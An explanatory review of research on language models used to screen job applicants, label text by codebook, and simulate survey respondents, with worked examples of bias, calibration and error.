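In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and suggested that post-training meant to remove bias had caused this. Gao and colleagues' results for OpenAI's models seem to fit an account in which models absorbed society's prejudice from pretraining, developers then overcorrected, and later training brought the models back to neutral. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. But the evidence for the first stage comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023 in the study, which had already been through post-training.

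Comparing base models with their post-trained versions tests the explanation more directly. Wang and colleagues compared ten such pairs, and the figures below are derived from the changes they report.

| Group | Advantage in base models | Advantage after post-training | Effect multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +2.6% | +13.5% | 5.0 |
| Black candidates | +1.9% | +10.0% | 5.1 |
| Disabled candidates | −3.4% | −8.4% | 2.5 |

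The base models already slightly favored women and Black candidates. Post-training strengthened this preference, so it wasn't correcting an opposite bias. It also increased the penalty for disability, which nobody trying to help disadvantaged groups would intend.

The base models hardly responded to qualifications either, and post-training multiplied the weight of every qualification by 3.4 to 4.5. Much of the growth in the effects of sex and race may therefore come from the models starting to use the information in the prompt at all. Relative to the weight of qualifications, the advantage for women grew by only 10 to 48 percent, and the penalty for disability shrank. But the absolute effect matters more to an applicant, because employers are unlikely to screen people with a base model that almost ignores qualifications.

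Wang and colleagues suggest that disabled candidates do worse because the training examples cover disability less. In the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, an open model with public training data, conversations defending equal standing were 34 percent rarer for disability than for gender and 40 percent rarer than for race. This pattern is consistent with their explanation, but it is only a correlation across three groups in one model family. Training another version of the model with more examples about disability would test the explanation properly.

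Post-training can also add a bias against a group. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of ten open models, using graduation dates to signal applicants' ages. The post-trained versions were 3.6 percent less likely to call back older applicants, and the change went in this direction in eight of the ten models. In Olmo, the change came from supervised fine-tuning, which developers can't simply leave out because it was also the stage that most improved the model's ability to choose the better-qualified candidate.

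Prompt instructions are a poor substitute for better training. In *Automating inequality?*, asking the models to be gender-neutral had almost no effect, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent, many times the gap that needed correcting.

### Associations that the answers don't show

A model whose answers show no gap might still represent some groups as less competent. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this in three small open models. They averaged each model's internal activity over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and separately over sentences by beginners. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to expertise. A person's expertise score is how far the model's activity lies along that direction when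 it reads about them.

To test whether the direction affects decisions, they pushed Gemma-2-2B's activity along it while the model screened 111 résumés for an IT job. The model normally recommended 50 percent of the candidates, but it recommended 75 percent when they pushed towards expertise and 25 percent when they pushed away from it.

The researchers also had the models answer work questions from users who mentioned their sex, race or income, and compared the expertise scores with the complexity of the answers. They report that race and sex affected the scores but left the complexity of the answers largely unchanged. However, in the caption to their chart of the results, they report no significant differences by gender or race, so the evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. The clearest difference was by income, and it also appeared in the answers. The steering experiment shows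 that a large shift can change who gets hired, but it does not show that the much smaller shifts caused by a person's group do so.

Keita and colleagues cite work in which models passed direct tests for prejudice but still followed stereotypes when comparing two candidates. Because hidden associations can affect some tasks and not others, an audit should test the model on the task the employer gives it, whether that is scoring applicants one at a time or choosing between them.

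### Rejection by every employer

Human employers have different prejudices, so an applicant unfairly rejected by one may do better with another. If many employers use similar models, they may all reject the same person. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that systems that share components, such as training data, would increasingly give the same people the same results.

The largest study of this question in real hiring is the Stanford-led *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, a classifier, rather than a language model, compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees. The scores did not use applicants' résumés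 or names.

Pooling all the jobs hid racial gaps here too. American regulators look for "adverse impact", which usually means that a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and that the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White ones, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. When the researchers checked each job separately, 10.6 percent of the jobs with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, even after correcting for the number of tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

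Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4 percent received no recommendation. The classifiers rejected 42 percent of applications on average, so if each decision were independent and every applicant had the same chance of rejection, only about 0.02 percent would be rejected all ten times (0.42^10). Some of the difference arises because weak applicants are weak everywhere. But in the largest field experiment on human employers, assuming independent decisions predicted the rate of repeated rejection very accurately. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against that person at several companies.

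The evidence for language models comes from simulation. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, all ten base models rejected the same 5.6 percent of applicants, and all ten post-trained models rejected the same 17.3 percent. Most of this agreement probably comes from the models' shared ability to recognise better qualifications, which is what employers want. But the share rejected by every post-trained model ranged from 12.2 percent in the most favoured combination of age, sex and race to 21.7 percent in the least favoured, mainly because of bias against older applicants. A small bias against older people does more harm when every employer's model has it, and an employer that tests only its own model would miss this.

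### Stereotypes learned on the job

All the biases described so far could come from what a model learned about real groups in training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, removed that possibility by inventing the groups. They adapted a game from psychology in which the player advises the mayor of a fictional city on hiring for 20 kinds of job, from doctor to janitor. Each opening has one candidate from each of four peoples, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks one and learns whether the hire succeeded. There are 40 openings, according to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*.

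In a hiring game, every candidate was equally likely to succeed at every job, but the players didn't know this. People began to match groups to jobs, and the 15 language models did so much more strongly. On a scale where 2 means complete segregation, people scored 0.84 and OpenAI's o3, the most extreme model, scored 1.83, according to ZURB's *The AI That Learns to Stereotype, and the Lawsuits Catching Up*. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the newer and larger models within a family segregated the groups more.

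The cause is too little exploration. Anyone who makes repeated decisions and learns from the results has to divide their choices between repeating what has worked and exploring what they haven't tried enough. Suppose every candidate has an 80 percent chance of success. A model hires an Aima doctor, who happens to fail, and then a Tufa doctor, who succeeds. From then on it hires only Tufa doctors, so its estimate of Aima doctors continues to rest on one failure. If it had hired ten more Aima doctors, about eight would have succeeded, and a record of about 8 out of 11 would have corrected the estimate.

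The Tufa doctors succeed 80 percent of the time, exactly as often as doctors chosen at random would, so an employer who judged the model by the success of its hires would not notice the mistake. Training that rewarded only successful hires would not discourage the habit either. More capable models did worse partly because they are better at noticing which earlier hires succeeded and act on it more consistently. That is usually an advantage, but here it means treating two or three chance results as a pattern.

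The Aima are an invented group, so the models can't have learned prejudices against them from the training data. Removing every stereotype from that data would therefore not prevent this bias. Training may still have given the models a general tendency to draw firm conclusions from a few examples.

The game exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the candidates differed only in group membership. With full résumés, a model would have better information to learn from. But an assistant that remembers an employer's past hires could form the same kind of stereotype about graduates of one college or people from one town. One remedy is to choose at random among equally qualified applicants some of the time, which keeps producing evidence about every group. A program should make the random choice, since the models are poor at choosing randomly.

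## How well do models sort text into fixed categories?

Text labels can usually be checked against correct answers, unlike most hiring decisions. In research, people produce those answers by following a codebook, a set of written definitions of the categories. Models match the human labels well when a category means the same thing to nearly everyone. They do worse when the codebook uses a familiar word in an unusual sense, or when the subject is sensitive.

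### Where models match human coders

In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli compared ChatGPT with crowd workers, who label text online for small payments. According to Halterman and Keith's *Codebook LLMs* (2024), ChatGPT was better at identifying a text's topic, stance and framing, and at judging whether it was relevant to a subject. It was given only a short description of each category. But beating crowd workers is a modest achievement, because they usually have less training than the research assistants who code texts for a major study.

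How well models sort text depends heavily on the kind of category. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report near-human accuracy on objective tasks, such as finding the names in a text, and less consistent results on psychological constructs, which people also disagree about. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) argue that the clarity of a category and the agreement among human coders often limit accuracy more than the model does. Their example is a rubric that scores how specific a student's study goal is, where "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0 and a goal that names the day and the articles to read scores 2. Four expert coders had an agreement score above 0.85, so a model should do about as well. When people agree only moderately,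 no model can match all of them at once.

Finer distinctions also make the task harder. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 1,033 examples from news reports. Each model had to classify what one named party had done to another, such as aid, threaten or protest against it.

They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of texts given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of texts deserving the label that get it):

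F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model labels 80 messages as complaints, 60 of them correctly, and there are 100 complaints in all, its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.60 and its F1 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

| Categories | Macro-F1 with category names only | Macro-F1 with a full codebook |
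|---|---|---|
| 2 (cooperation or conflict) | 0.893 | 0.914 |
| 4 | 0.597 | 0.808 |
| 15 | 0.457 | 0.633 |

Definitions hardly help models sort text into two categories, cooperation and conflict, because nearly everyone knows the difference. Definitions help a lot with fifteen categories, but the models still make many mistakes. All four models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, and the leading assistants of 2026 would probably score higher.

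### The familiar word and the written definition

Halterman and Keith compare two projects that count protests. One includes rallies in support of a person or cause, and the other leaves them out. A model that relies on the everyday meaning of "protest" will give a supportive rally the same label in both projects, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Halterman and Keith tested whether models apply a changed definition by keeping a category's name but adding an exception for documents that discuss an elephant. They also added a remark about elephants to the document. The label should change only when both additions are present, so they tried all four combinations and required the right answer in every one. Two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, did poorly. The test overstates the problem somewhat, because these models also mislabelled many unaltered documents, with F1 scores of 0.53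 and 0.57. A model fails the test on those documents even if it handles the exception correctly.

Scores also fell when Halterman and Keith replaced the category names with placeholders such as "LABEL_1", or swapped the names between definitions. In one comparison, Mistral-7B did better with the names alone than with names and one-sentence definitions. This looks like the same tendency towards common answers that leads models to solve the famous version of a riddle when they are given an altered one.

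He and colleagues ran both tests on their news reports. With swapped names, F1 was never above 0.19. With placeholders and the full codebook, it was 0.52, not far below the accuracy of 0.62 with real names, though the two measures differ slightly. Models can apparently use a category's definition when its name has no familiar meaning that conflicts with it. However, the original names remained in parts of the prompts, so the models in the swapped test received conflicting instructions, and familiar meanings alone can't explain their very low scores.

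Reversing the order of the entries in the full codebook changed 21 percent of the labels, although every name and definition stayed the same. Accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625 because the new mistakes roughly offset the corrections. A researcher could still report different events for a particular country depending on the order of the entries.

Models can classify text more accurately when the codebook is laid out better. Halterman and Keith rewrote each codebook so that every category had a definition, clarifications and, where available, examples of what does and doesn't count. This raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.51 to 0.65 on American protests, but made little difference on party manifestos, which have 142 categories and where no score exceeded 0.21. Further training on human-labelled examples helped more, raising Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.53 to 0.82 on reports of political violence in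 Pakistan. Most of that improvement came from the first tenth of about 21,000 examples.

Another remedy is to apply the codebook's rules outside the model. In the codebook that He and colleagues used, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, holding one as a protest and ending one as yielding. An older system splits such decisions into simple statements, has a model judge whether the text supports each one, and applies the rules through a fixed decision tree. It scored 0.824 on the fifteen categories, compared with 0.633 for the models that read the whole codebook, but people had to write the statements and the tree.

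### A category without a definition

If a prompt doesn't define a category, a model can apply only the category's everyday meaning, and nobody can check whether its labels are correct. The US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used such a prompt in 2025 to review grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities had already awarded. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) sued over the resulting cuts, and its list of court exhibits includes a spreadsheet for which a DOGE staffer, Justin Fox, submitted 1,162 grant descriptions to ChatGPT. The prompt included the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and instructions to begin with "Yes" or "No" and answer in under 120 characters.

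According to the ruling that Techdirt (2026) quotes, Fox testified that he hadn't defined "DEI" for ChatGPT and had no idea how it understood the term. He also didn't ask it to consider a project's purpose, methods or scholarly substance. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) puts the cuts at more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. The staffers also searched for keywords, as ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports, so ChatGPT's answers were only part of the process.

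McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the terminations were unlawful. She rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT, not officials, decided which grants to cut, and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*.

The model may not have made a mistake in the ordinary sense. One of the terminated grants concerned Jewish women who survived Nazi persecution. "Yes" is the right answer for that project if "DEI" covers any work about women or a minority, but not if it means hiring policies and staff training. If the staff had written a definition before the model read the grants, they would have had to choose between these meanings, and someone could then have checked a sample of the model's answers.

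### A lean towards one label

Even with good definitions, a model may favour one label whatever the text, for example because that label is a more common word or comes last in the prompt. Running the usual prompt on a message with no content, such as "N/A", measures this bias, because any preference the model then shows must come from the prompt and the labels.

A technique called contextual calibration uses the result as a correction. It divides each label's probability for a real message by its probability for the empty one, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

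corrected P(label) ∝ P(label | message) / P(label | empty message)

| | complaint | question | praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty message | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Real message | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Real divided by empty | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.80 |
| Corrected probability | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

In this invented example, the uncorrected model labels the message a complaint. But the message nearly triples the probability of praise and lowers the probabilities of the other two categories, so praise is the better label.

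The correction assumes that the three kinds of message are equally common. If 60 percent of the company's messages are complaints, 30 percent questions and 10 percent praise, the corrected figures have to be multiplied by those shares, which brings back the original probabilities. In that case the lean was right, as with "Smith" on the smudged delivery form. Labelling a small sample by hand can provide an estimate of the shares.

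The method also has practical limits. "N/A" might look like a complaint about a broken form, so averaging over several empty inputs is safer. The method requires the labels' probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. It is better suited to models that answer directly, because reasoning written before the answer often determines the label. Since it makes the same adjustment for every message, it can't correct a bias that appears only with certain kinds of content.

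### Hate speech and abortion

In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, for bias on sensitive content by comparing their labels for tweets with human labels.

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets labelled hateful | Offensive tweets missed | Other tweets labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 72.9% | 3.1% |
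| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 18.1% |

People labelled 43 percent of the tweets in the hate-speech test as hateful, while Mistral labelled 75 percent as hateful and Qwen 71 percent. Zephyr, by contrast, missed nearly three quarters of offensive language.

Kotte attributes these errors to social-desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that seems most acceptable. A model might avoid a harsh label because it is unpleasant, or apply it too often so as not to seem permissive. But an explanation that fits errors in both directions is hard to test, and the three models differ in their pretraining as well as their post-training. Some of the errors may also arise because a model applies a broader definition of hate speech than the human coders, which would make it appear to overuse the label. The models also don't divide as neatly as Kotte's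 account suggests, because on offensive language all three missed a larger share of offensive tweets than the share of other tweets they wrongly flagged.

The results on abortion were more consistent. People labeled 67.5 percent of 280 tweets as against abortion. Mistral and Qwen each labeled 43.9 percent that way and Zephyr 27.9 percent, and all three used the neutral label too often. Someone relying on these labels would describe a mostly opposed set of tweets as divided. Changing the prompt didn't solve this. Asking for brief reasoning raised Mistral's figure to 53.9 percent but lowered Qwen's to 40.7 percent, and adding language about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's to 37.1 percent.

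A model can also get the total right while mislabeling many individual texts. Zephyr correctly estimated that 43.0 percent of 500 tweets were hateful, but it missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the 285 others, so the errors cancelled out. Anyone who used those labels to find out which accounts post hate speech, or whether it had increased since last year, could get the wrong answer.

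### Labelling in Bangla

Models have less text to learn from in most languages than in English. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 online comments in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. Three graduate students had sorted the comments into six categories, five of them for kinds of harmful speech such as harassment, violence and propaganda. The models scored poorly in the main test. GPT-4o mini, for example, had an F1 score of 42 percent when the prompt gave it the identity of a politician.

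The researchers also tested whether labels changed when they altered only the prompt's description of who was doing the labelling. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31 percent of its labels between "journalist" and "not journalist", while the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B changed fewer than 1 percent between "female" and "not female". Larger models weren't reliably better or steadier. Most models wrote explanations that closely resembled the human ones even when they chose the wrong label, so a convincing explanation is little evidence that the label is right.

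The experiment had no English version, so the low scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the language. Hasan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did much worse in Bangla, Turkish and Marathi than in English. But the six categories also overlap, and a threat can easily count as both harassment and violence. Accuracy rose when the researchers reduced the number of labels, most of all when they removed "offensive". The exact scores also warrant caution, because in a separate test of prompt wording, on comments about gender, they report F1 scores above 75 percent for the steadiest models, far above those in the main test.

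### Equal scores, different mistakes

Two models can get the same score on a standard test by getting different questions right. Researchers often overlook this when they choose a model by its score and assume that another with a similar score would do equally well. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Even among models that got more than 60 percent right, any two gave different answers to between 16 and 38 percent of the questions.

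When the labels feed into a statistical analysis, it matters which texts a model gets wrong. Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patients, about half of whom took a new antibiotic that multiplied the odds of an allergic reaction by 2.7. Three simulated annotators read the patients' notes to find the reactions. The table converts the regression results into odds.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect on the odds |
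|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | × 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of reactions in patients on the drug, 1% in others | 93.6% | × 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in patients on the drug, 30% in others | 93.8% | × 4.2 |

Random errors make the difference between the groups look smaller. Errors concentrated in one group can make it look smaller or larger, and here they distorted it more than the random errors did, even though accuracy was much higher.

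Yang and Wang then reanalysed two published studies using labels from eight models. One was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American pupils. Trained people had scored the pupils' essays, and their scores gave an effect of 0.44. Labels from all eight models also showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. Scores from gpt-oss-120B matched the human ones best, but didn't give the estimate closest to 0.44.

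The other study had found that economic reports on Russian state television were more likely to credit officials for good news than to blame them for bad news. Labels from two gpt-oss models reproduced this result, while labels from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B supported the opposite conclusion. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on about half of the news items. The original labels came from crowd workers, so the models that departed from them aren't necessarily wrong. But a researcher who used only one model would not know that another, equally reasonable choice would reverse the finding.

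### How often the conclusion changes

Two studies can't show how common such reversals are, but *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 37 labelling tasks from published social science. The researchers had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using at least five prompts per task, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on human labels and on model labels, then checked whether both showed a significant difference in the same direction or both showed no significant difference.

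They call a wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings "LLM hacking", even when it is accidental. With GPT-4o's labels, the analysis found a difference in 26.3 percent of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, it missed 31.7 percent and reversed 4.3 percent. The overall risk gives the two kinds of case equal weight:

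(26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2 = 31 percent

The risk was 32 percent for the largest Llama model, 50 percent for the smallest, and 53 percent for completely random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by an average of 41 percent.

Borderline results account for some of this. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a false finding nearly 70 percent of the time. A second team of human coders would probably overturn some of those results too, so the 31 percent is not all model error. However, the errors remained common when the p-value was far from the threshold. The researchers had also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which should have made the labelling easier than in ordinary research.

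High accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not eliminate it. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 93 percent still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Prompt wording had little effect on average. Whether the prompt was detailed or included examples accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in this risk.

A dishonest researcher, though, needs only one combination of model and prompt that gives the desired result, whatever the average effect. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, Baumann and colleagues found a combination that produced a false finding. For 98 percent of those with a real difference, they found one that hid it. When they used only the seven best models, the figures were 70 and 68 percent. These rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. If 35 independent tests each had a 5 percent chance of a false positive,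 at least one would give a false positive 83 percent of the time. Readers of the finished paper couldn't tell that the researcher had tried many combinations and reported only one.

Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before they start and report the results from all of them. Yang and Wang suggest repeating the main analysis with several strong models. Comparing the results shows when a conclusion depends on one model's mistakes, but it misses mistakes that all the models share. For example, all three of Kotte's models undercounted the tweets against abortion, an error that showed up only in comparison with the human labels.

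## Can simulated respondents replace real ones?

In a simulated survey, the model supplies the answers itself instead of labeling text that people wrote, such as tweets. The main attraction is lower cost, because real respondents are hard to reach. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) estimates that only 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans respond to a pollster's calls and texts. Simulations can come close to real polls on familiar political questions, but they do much worse on new questions and at predicting particular people's answers or the size of an experiment's effect.

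A demographic persona describes a type of person through traits such as age, sex, income and party. A digital twin represents one real person, and its prompt contains that person's earlier answers or a long interview with them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) put one person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters, in each twin's prompt. Companies often call both kinds "digital twins", so a buyer has to ask what the prompt contains.

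### Four different targets

A simulation can be used to estimate a population average, the differences between groups, one person's answers, or the effect of an experimental treatment. It can get any one of these right and still get the others wrong. Suppose that in the town where 60 percent of residents favour a new bus lane, half of all residents commute by bus and half drive.

| | Bus commuters in favour | Drivers in favour | Whole town |
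|---|---|---|---|
| Real town | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Simulation with groups evened out | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Simulation with groups exaggerated | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| Simulation shifted down | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Two of these simulations get the town's average exactly right and the difference between the groups badly wrong. The shifted one does the opposite.

A simulation could match every figure in the top row and still assign answers to the wrong residents. If it assigned them at random within each group, it would match the answers of 60 percent of residents, no better than answering "favour" for everyone.

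Suppose a leaflet raises real support from 60 to 63 percent. If simulated support rises from 40 to 43 percent, both estimates are 20 points too low, but the estimated effect is exactly right because the errors cancel. If simulated support instead rises from 59 to 67 percent, each estimate is within 4 points of the real figure, but the leaflet looks nearly three times as effective as it was.

### The first tests

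Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) popularized the method with *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3 descriptions of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running election survey, and had it predict how each one voted. The predictions matched 90 percent of the actual votes, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* But a person's vote is easy to predict from their party and ideology.

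In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tried ChatGPT on the same survey. The overall averages looked similar to the human ones, but the simulated answers varied far less than the real ones, and the same prompt gave different results over three months.

The two models may differ because of post-training. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalyzed GPT-3's answers to four ANES attitude questions and found that their typical spread was 99 percent of the human spread. In three newer datasets, which used later models, it was 49 to 63 percent. GPT-3 was a base model, while the later models had been through post-training, which tends to concentrate a model's answers. But the questions also differed, and the GPT-3 figure is based on only four of them.

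### Turning a written reply into a rating

The strongest commercial evidence for simulation comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, by Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) at Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs. They had 57 surveys in which 9,300 people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. When the researchers asked GPT-4o personas for a number, the answer was usually 3, whereas most real people chose 4 or 5.

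They therefore let each persona reply in a short sentence and converted the sentence into a rating. An embedding model turns the reply and five reference statements, one for each rating, into lists of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction. The probability of rating r is

P(r) ∝ similarity to statement r − lowest similarity among the five

Suppose the reply is "I'd probably buy it" and the similarities are as follows.

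| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| After subtracting the lowest | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Probability | 0% | 6% | 19% | 44% | 31% |

The reply could mean a 4 or a 5, and the method keeps that ambiguity. Without the subtraction, every rating would get between 18 and 22 percent, because an embedding model produces similar embeddings for all short statements about buying something.

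This brought the distribution of simulated ratings much closer to the real one. GPT-4o's similarity score rose from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 means the two distributions are identical.

The study's best-known figure, 90 percent of human reliability, measures how well the simulation ranks the 57 products by average rating, not how many simulated consumers gave the right answer. To estimate the highest correlation they could expect, the researchers repeatedly split each survey's participants into two halves and correlated the product averages from the halves. The simulation's correlation with the real averages was 90 percent of that ceiling. If the two halves had correlated at 0.80, for example, the simulation would have correlated at 0.72.

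In a further experiment, Maier and colleagues removed all demographic details from the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash then produced an even more realistic spread of ratings, at 0.91, and the correct average of 4.0, but its ranking score fell from 92 to 50 percent. Checking only the spread would have favored the version that was much worse at telling good products from bad ones.

The researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may work less well on others. Personal care products are also a favourable subject, since the web has many reviews of them. The personas reproduced differences by age and income fairly well, but not those by sex, region or ethnicity.

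The results for coffee were much worse. Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, found that simulated consumers were wrong by an average of 19.8 points on questions about awareness, usage and demand. The model greatly overestimated how many people drink a lot of coffee and inflated the results for well-known brands. The two results are compatible because overestimating every product by the same amount preserves the ranking but makes an estimate of market size wrong.

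### Familiar questions and new ones

Verasight, which ran the coffee test, sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in simulations failing. But it describes its methods in detail, and for its fourth experiment Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest simulated poll they could.

The researchers drew 1,000 people from American census records and used statistical models trained on about 15,000 real interviews to guess each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote and other traits. For each of these personas, GPT-5.4 gave the probability of every possible answer to 16 questions, and the researchers weighted and averaged the results. The table shows how far the simulated percentages were from the real ones on some of the questions.

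| Question | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, Democrat or Republican | 1.8 |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The first two errors are about as large as the difference you would expect between two real polls of 1,000 people. Party and past vote almost determine the answers to those questions, and models could learn from thousands of published polls on Trump. The US operation in Venezuela happened after GPT-5.4's training, so neither advantage applied. An earlier Verasight experiment on 52 mostly non-political questions had an average error of 14.5 points.

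Increasing the number of simulated personas from 500 to 5,000 lowered the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The errors come from the model and from the guesses about each persona's politics, so adding more personas doesn't remove them.

Arbitrary details of the prompt also affect the results. Listing the same facts about the respondents in a different order can change an estimate of overall opinion by ten percentage points or more, whereas random error in a poll of 1,000 people is usually within about three. Pollsters have no principled way to choose the order.

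The Pew Research Center, a non-profit that runs its own polls, compared simulated surveys with high-quality real ones in September 2026. Its report, *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith et al., 2026), concludes that digital twins estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Pew's agreement with Verasight adds some support to this conclusion, though Pew too has long relied on surveying real people.

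### A forecast made before the answer existed

A model may reproduce an old poll because the result was in its training data. To rule that out, Verasight simulated voters in 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before the November 2026 election. It used GPT-6-sol and 1,000 personas per state, then compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same day.

| | Typical error in the margin | Average lean towards Republicans | Winners called |
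|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated voters | 8.3 points | 5.7 points | 9 of 14 |
| Polling averages | 6.4 points | 3.8 points | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss. Much of it comes from the lean that all the races shared. Removing that lean leaves an error of about 6.0 points for the simulation (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and 5.1 for the polls. Calibrating the personas' politics partly to the 2024 election, which Trump won, may have added to the lean.

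The polls did slightly better than the simulation on every measure, though the exact gap is uncertain because the test covered only 14 races, which share a national swing. The results are stronger evidence that simulation cannot yet replace polling. The test also favoured simulation, because the choice between a Democrat and a Republican depends heavily on party.

### Why groups come out exaggerated in one test and evened out in another

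In a chapter of the Pew study, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, Smith and colleagues report that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. This seems to conflict with Verasight's 16-question experiment, in which simulated Democrats weren't far enough to the left and simulated Republicans weren't far enough to the right. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans.

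The most likely explanation is how the answers were collected. Suppose 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of another support a policy, and the prompts contain nothing that distinguishes supporters from opponents within each group.

| Method | First group | Second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real survey | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| One answer per persona, always the likeliest | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
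| Average of stated probabilities, if the model is too cautious | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

If an assistant drew each answer at random from accurate probabilities, it would give the right result, but assistants are bad at random draws and tend to repeat the most likely option. Asking the assistant to state the probability of each answer avoids this problem. The error then depends on whether the stated probabilities are too close to equal.

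Verasight's own results support this explanation. In its first experiment, Verasight asked GPT-4o-mini for one answer per persona, and the simulation exaggerated groups' views. Futurism reports that it overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 points. On a question about zoning rules, it inflated support for both sides and produced almost no "don't know" answers. In the later experiments, Verasight asked for probabilities, and the simulation understated differences between parties. In the Senate test, it also got the direction of most group differences right but made them too small. The model changed between the experiments as well, so the switch to probabilities may not be the only reason the results differed.

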